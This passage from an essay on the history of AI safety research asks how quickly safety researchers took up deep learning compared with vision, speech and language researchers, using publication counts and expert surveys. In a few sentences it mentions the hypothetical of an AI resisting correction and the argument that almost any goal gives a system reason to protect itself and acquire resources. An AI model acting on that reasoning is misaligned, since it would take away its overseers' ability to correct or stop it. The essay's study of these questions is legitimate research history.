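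The same thing can happen across subjects. According to Nesta, subjects with high adoption of deep learning grew from less than 20 percent of the computer science papers in 2007 to more than 40 percent a decade later. If a quarter of the papers in those subjects had always used deep learning and no others had, this growth alone would have raised the overall share from 5 percent to 10. Klinger and colleagues measured a fivefold rise, so most of it must have come from changes within subjects, though newcomers could still have caused those changes.

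Author counts show that there were many newcomers. Li and colleagues date the growth in the number of AI researchers from 2015. Gururaja and colleagues found that the number of people publishing for the first time in the ACL Anthology had grown exponentially since the mid-2010s. In the speech and language publications that Mariani and colleagues studied, the number of authors rose from 6,562 in 2015 to 13,299 in 2020, so more than half of the 2020 authors had not published in 2015.

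That comparison somewhat exaggerates the turnover, because two large conferences, LREC and COLING, meet only in even-numbered years, and some 2020 authors had published before but not in 2015. A better measure is the share of each year's authors who had never before published in any of the 34 journals and conferences. That share fell for decades, to about 32 percent in 2011, then rose to 43 percent in 2020.

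Acoustic modelling had passed its majority date by 2015, before most of this growth, and by then Sainath was finding very few papers without neural networks. Newcomers alone are unlikely to have caused this, so many established speech researchers must have switched or stopped publishing on the subject. Deng, for example, had built a rival speech model before he took up neural networks, and Malik and Fua made a similar change in vision.

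Language researchers reached their majority date around 2017, in the middle of the growth, so newcomers probably account for more of that change. Zhang and colleagues found language researchers taking up new methods faster than ever, but they counted papers, so part of that speed may also have come from new people. Departures had some effect too. One researcher told Gururaja and colleagues that people from linguistics departments had left the field because its focus on machine learning alienated them.

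Of the ten people with the most speech and language papers by 2015, only two were among the twelve most productive authors of the next five years. Dropping off the list was not a sign of resistance to deep learning, since Deng, who had done as much as anyone to promote it in speech, added only nine papers. Dong Yu, his former colleague at Microsoft, was established before 2015 and was on the new list.

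Converts and newcomers are also hard to separate because they write papers together. By 2020 the average speech or language paper had more than four authors, and only 3 percent of papers had a single author. When a new student persuades a supervisor to try a neural network, their paper has both a newcomer and a convert as authors. To measure conversion properly, someone would have to record when each researcher who was publishing before 2012 first used deep learning.

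So few people worked on safety research that we can see much of this without counting them. MIRI's machine learning programme soon shrank, and deep learning researchers such as Schulman began publishing on safety. So deep learning's share of safety research grew mostly because deep learning researchers joined the field, while most of the established safety researchers kept their methods.

That resembles what probably happened in language processing more than what happened in speech recognition. MIRI's statements are therefore better evidence than *Concrete Problems* of how long the doubters took to change their minds.

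### What a count of safety papers would need

Counting safety publications in a way comparable with the counts for vision or computer science would require a list of the field's papers, chosen without regard to method. The choice of search terms could decide the result. A search for "reward hacking" would find mostly machine learning papers, while a search for "superintelligence" would find more philosophy.

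The list would also have to include technical reports, books and forum posts, because Klinger and colleagues' rule of keeping only published papers would remove some of MIRI's reports and Christiano's 2015 posts. Someone would have to decide whether a short post should count as much as a book. MIRI's decision in 2018 to keep most new results private would leave a gap at the end of the period.

Readers would then have to classify each work from its full text, preferably without knowing who wrote it or when. They would need at least three categories: work that trains or examines deep networks, theory intended for machine learning systems, and everything else. MIRI's 2016 agenda belongs in the second. Deep learning's share of MIRI's work that year could be close to a majority or near zero, depending on whether that category counts as deep learning.

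Even a careful count would give an imprecise date, because there were so few papers. If half of the papers in a year use deep learning, chance alone gives that share a margin of error of roughly

2 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where n is the number of papers. This treats the papers that appeared as a sample of those that researchers might have published. For the 602 papers at CVPR 2015 the margin is about 4 percentage points, but for a group that publishes 20 papers a year it is about 22. Mistakes in classification matter more as well, since each doubtful paper shifts the share by 5 points in the small group and by less than a fifth of a point at CVPR.

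If the share were rising by 10 points a year, a margin of 4 points would make the majority date uncertain by about five months either way. A margin of 22 points would make it uncertain by more than two years either way. That is a total range of more than four years, longer than the period from AlexNet to *Concrete Problems*.

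## Whether these fields are a fair yardstick for safety research

Even a perfect count of safety papers would not settle whether safety researchers should have moved as fast as vision or language researchers. Of the five main arguments about whether the comparison is fair, four are reasons to think it is too harsh on safety researchers, and one is a reason to think it is too lenient.

### Safety research had no score

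Researchers in a task field had a strong reason to switch once a deep network beat their established methods, because everyone could see the scores and anyone who kept an old method had to explain why theirs were worse. Safety research had no comparable score. If it had had a standard test in 2012 of how often a robot broke things while doing its job, a network that halved the breakages might have won over safety researchers as quickly as AlexNet won over vision researchers.

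Benchmark scores also made switching to deep learning good for a researcher's career. Language researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that reviewers accepted only one kind of result without further justification, a better benchmark score. The first paper to apply a successful new method to an old task was easy to write and likely to work, and some interviewees had written such papers early in their careers as insurance against riskier projects. Most of them thought little of this work, though one joked that these were their own most cited papers. A safety researcher who took up deep learning in 2013 could not expect these rewards.

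But safety researchers could see other fields' scores. The ImageNet results were public, and they changed Krueger's expectations within weeks, although he was not a vision researcher. By the end of 2012, deep networks had beaten the old methods in two fields and several large companies were using them, which was evidence even for an outsider who may struggle to tell whether a gain of ten points matters. Manning did not wait for a decisive result in his own field, language, either. The lack of a score in their own field explains why safety researchers did not start training networks, but it is a much weaker explanation for why their expectations about future AI did not change.

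### A field whose job was to look ahead

The comparison may also be too lenient on safety researchers. Vision researchers worked on labelling images and didn't have to predict what AI would look like in 2030, whereas safety researchers had made such predictions part of their work. If they are judged as forecasters, they should have recognised the importance of deep learning before language researchers did, but they were 11 months behind.

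A report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), supports part of this argument. In its chapter on ethics and safety, a team led by Conitzer and Stuart Russell writes that philosophers such as Bostrom took over speculating about the future once AI researchers had learned to avoid it. If the wider field had left the question to people like Bostrom, the fact that the field had not answered it is not much of a defence.

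The usual reply is that most experts did not then see deep learning as a route to general AI, so safety researchers had no expert opinion to follow. The best evidence from the time is *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by two members of FHI, Müller and Bostrom (2016). They questioned four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, starting the month after AlexNet's win. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could choose any number of approaches from a list.

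| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine many mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Methods taken from neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

The reply is right that most respondents did not choose neural networks. But only about 14 more of the roughly 170 respondents chose cognitive science, the top answer, and nearly twice as many chose neural networks as chose logic-based systems. Some of those who chose neuroscience or large datasets may also have had something like deep learning in mind.

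The sample was small and mixed. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. The largest group, 72 people, had attended conferences on general AI and its risks that FHI hosted or organised in Oxford. Only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. But on this question, Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups, except on copying a whole human brain into a computer, which none of the most cited researchers chose.

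By the middle of 2013, FHI's own survey had found that about two in five respondents thought neural networks might be among the main contributors to human-level AI. Safety researchers could have acted on this possibility without being convinced of it. For example, a community of twenty researchers that gave deep learning a one in four chance of leading to general AI could sensibly have asked five of them to work on it as a hedge. Nothing suggests that as many as five safety researchers were doing so in 2013. The survey also shows only what people thought in the first months after AlexNet, so it is a better excuse for a slow start than for a delay until 2016.

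### What AI researchers believed in 2022 and 2025

Two later surveys show how slowly AI researchers came to see deep learning as a route to general AI, and how many never did.

The first was the NLP Community Metasurvey of May and June 2022, which Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) report in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* It asked NLP researchers whether, given the data and computing power that could come to exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17 percent agreed or weakly agreed.

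Respondents also guessed how many others would agree, and their average guess was 47 percent. This was the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual agreement. The field's most visible debates had evidently made belief in scaling look far more common than it was, so an outsider who followed them would have badly misjudged expert opinion.

The question set a high bar, because anyone who could think of a single important problem that needed a new idea should have said no. On another question, which was easier to agree with, 57 percent said that recent work on large models, for example in language modelling and reinforcement learning, was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey deliberately left AGI undefined and told people to use the meaning they preferred. The share who thought deep learning was the likely route to AGI was probably between 17 and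 57 percent, since someone can think a step is significant and still expect the rest of the way to require something else.

About half of the respondents thought some important problems would need explicit representations of language structure from linguistic theory, and about half thought some would need strong assumptions built in by experts. By 2022 neural networks had been the field's main method for about five years, so many language researchers were routinely using deep learning without expecting it to be enough on its own for every important problem.

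The results cover 327 respondents who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of all researchers who met that standard. The sample leaned towards Americans, who made up 58 percent of it but only 35 percent of the ACL's members, and towards users of Twitter, where more than a third of respondents had heard of the survey. This bias could easily have made a minority view look like the majority view of 57 percent, but it is unlikely to have reduced support for a majority view to 17 percent.

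OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, and many of the tasks these researchers worked on soon looked much easier. That made the sceptical majority look too cautious about what scaling could do for language, but it did not prove the minority right, because the question was about every important problem.

The second survey was part of AAAI's March 2025 report. Of its 475 respondents, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. The result that attracted the most attention was that 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (quoted in O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

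That percentage may describe fewer than 475 people, because respondents could skip subjects. Only 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. AAAI also has a long history in symbolic AI, and its members may be more sceptical than the people who train the largest models. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 62 percent thought that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system that reasoned as well as a person. This suggests that many respondents doubted deep learning itself, and did not just think it needed improvement.

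Others in the debate accept deep learning but disagree about which kind will lead to general AI. Fortune (2025) contrasted the AAAI result with statements by Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Amodei, by then at Anthropic, who thought AGI might arrive as early as 2026. It noted that such forecasts help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on chips and power, which gives the companies a reason to be optimistic. LeCun, then at Meta, said that scaling up large language models would not produce human-level AI. He had built neural networks long before they were fashionable, and he was rejecting only one use of deep learning.

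In the months after March 2025, deep learning systems solved olympiad mathematics in ordinary language and matched a well-known planner on standard planning tasks, which many symbolic researchers had thought out of reach for such methods. Optimists can attribute this to scaling current approaches, while sceptics can answer that making the models larger was not enough, because developers also had to add a great deal of reinforcement learning. LeCun still held his view in September 2026, and people still disagreed about whether any existing system should be called AGI.

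The surveys strengthen the reply about expert opinion. If specialists were still divided almost ten years after AlexNet, it seems harsh to blame safety researchers for being unsure in 2013. O'Donovan and colleagues, however, object to treating AI researchers as having privileged access to the future. They cite sociological research predicting that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. AI researchers had also been wrong about deep learning before. Someone whose job was to look ahead could reasonably have given AI researchers' doubts less weight than a speech or vision researcher would.

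### New problems instead of new tools

Task fields could keep their problems and change only their tools. Speech engineers, for example, replaced the GMM but kept the rest of the recogniser. A researcher studying how a program could trust its successor had no part to replace with a neural network. To work on deep learning, a safety researcher had to find a safety problem that existing networks had, and then persuade others that it mattered.

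This makes a delay easier to understand. Language researchers described to Gururaja and colleagues a cycle in which work on a method's flaws, such as bias or the difficulty of interpreting it, comes after the first wave of successes. Safety research on deep learning has more in common with that later work. Researchers in the first wave in vision were still collecting the method's easy successes, so comparing safety researchers with them means comparing people at different stages of the cycle.

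But researchers could have studied two suitable problems early on. The first was robustness, the ability to keep working when the inputs change. Steinhardt's example of a name-finding program that failed on unfamiliar text came from 2006. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, mostly at Google and New York University, showed that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make a deep network mislabel it. Anyone worried about AI that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere could have started by studying robustness.

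The second problem was reward design, or how to give a system a goal that matches what people want. DeepMind's Atari program, which appeared the same month, was a deep network trained to maximise a score, so a researcher could already have asked what happens when the score is slightly wrong. The 2017 human preferences experiment used the same seven games. But its simulated robots learned with an algorithm published in 2015, and shared deep learning software was still poor in 2013. A small group could have done simple versions of this research by 2014, and more ambitious ones a year or two later. Having to find new problems therefore explains part of the delay to June 2016, but probably less than half of it.

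### Theory about any capable agent

Some safety researchers chose theory because they wanted results that would hold whatever method people used to build advanced AI. On this view, asking when they switched to deep learning makes as little sense as asking when cryptographers did. Nesta found almost no deep learning in large parts of computer science, and people don't generally describe the researchers there as late adopters.

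This theory has contributed some of the questions that people working on real systems study. Conitzer and Russell's team still presents one of the oldest arguments about capable agents, that almost any goal gives a system a reason to protect itself and acquire resources. The argument does not depend on how the system is built, and it has outlasted several changes of method. MIRI also worked on how to build an AI that does not resist correction. The Future of Life Institute included this problem in its list of research priorities in 2015, and FHI and DeepMind worked on it together a year later.

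It is much harder to find solutions that came from agent foundations. Developers mostly align current systems by training them on human judgements, a method that came from machine learning researchers. Löb's theorem and the partial solutions to the problem of trusting a successor have no evident role in it. AAAI does report that formal reasoning techniques, many older than the deep learning boom, now help researchers check neural networks, for example by proving that small changes to an input will not change the answer. But those techniques came mostly from people who verified hardware and software, not from MIRI.

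Defenders of the theory can answer that practical work has not solved the problem either. Conitzer and Russell's team calls today's alignment methods "extremely brittle" and doubts that any of them is the right approach. The team also says that as late as 2020 most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system with plain English instructions, such as asking it to answer as a wise and peaceful person would. Few people in 2014, whether they preferred theory or experiments, could have predicted which research would be useful.

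This defence covers theorists' choice of work but not their expectations. A researcher could prove theorems about ideal agents and still believe that the first dangerous system would be a neural network. MIRI held roughly this position after 2016, but when it chose theory earlier, it also underestimated deep learning.

### Who was available to do the work

The safety community also had few people who knew how to train a neural network. In 2012 only a handful of research groups worked on deep learning, and companies were soon competing for their graduates. MIRI's small team came largely from other subjects. Vision researchers could switch to deep learning more easily because they already had students, computers and a stock of labelled images.

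The community arguably caused part of the shortage itself. MIRI looked for people who were good at the problems it had chosen, and its reading list left applicants little time for practical machine learning. It could have hired differently or paid a few students to learn it. Hinton's online course was free, and Krueger went from watching it to joining a leading deep learning group in about a year. The equipment was not always expensive either. Computing for the later human preferences experiment cost little.

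Lack of money is a better excuse for safety researchers before 2015 than after. In 2013 MIRI had almost no full-time researchers, so it had made few hiring decisions that could have been wrong. By 2015 it could afford a small team, and Musk's donation was available for safety research at universities.

Recruitment also depended on who was willing to join. Most AI researchers found worries about AI safety strange, as Krueger's colleagues in Montreal had shown. A young researcher with a good reputation in deep learning could damage it by joining a safety institute. The wider field's attitude therefore contributed to the shortage of recruits, which makes that field an awkward standard for faulting safety researchers.

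Even so, an institute as small as MIRI did not need most of the field to agree with it. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent of the answers concerned existential risk, and another 4 percent concerned alignment and control. The question drew 3,718 answers, so those shares come to roughly 110 and 150 people. The numbers were surely lower in 2013, when the field was smaller and the subject less respectable, and a person's greatest worry is not necessarily a reason to change jobs. Still, the survey shows that a small minority of a large field can include more people than the early institutes could have employed.

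### Three meanings of acceptance

Whether safety researchers were late depends heavily on what they were supposed to accept. There is little evidence that they were late to accept that deep learning was a useful tool for certain jobs. MIRI's 2014 agenda took for granted that a program could learn to recognise cats. Safety researchers had few uses for such a tool at that time, so the fact that they didn't use it is almost no evidence of what they believed.

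If safety researchers were supposed to make deep learning their main method, they were clearly behind. Most vision researchers had probably done this by 2015 and most language researchers by 2017, while MIRI had not by the end of 2018. But the comparison is least fair here, because safety researchers had no score to improve, no existing problem to apply deep learning to, and few people trained in it, which all made it harder to change methods. Those working on theory also had a reason not to try. Planning researchers are a closer match than vision researchers, and most of them kept their methods too.

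The question that mattered most for safety was whether deep learning was a likely route to general AI. The dates when speech and vision researchers switched to deep learning are of little use here, because they could switch without forming a view on that question. In November 2016 Christiano was already planning for general AI built from existing methods, and by the spring of 2017 MIRI's staff thought it more likely than before that general AI would resemble those methods. Neither claimed to be sure. Yet more than five years later only 57 percent of language researchers agreed that recent large models were a significant step towards AGI, and in 2025 most respondents to AAAI's survey still doubted that scaling would be enough. The survey questions differed from the one Christiano and MIRI were asking, so nobody can calculate a lag from them. But by the end of 2016 some safety researchers were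 probably ahead of most AI researchers in taking deep learning seriously as a route to general AI.

Safety researchers look worse between 2012 and 2015. Yudkowsky had expected other methods to succeed first, and most of the work the early institutes published in those years gave deep learning no special place. Many experts shared that view, which is a good defence for a speech researcher but a weaker one for someone who had set out to foresee more than the experts did.
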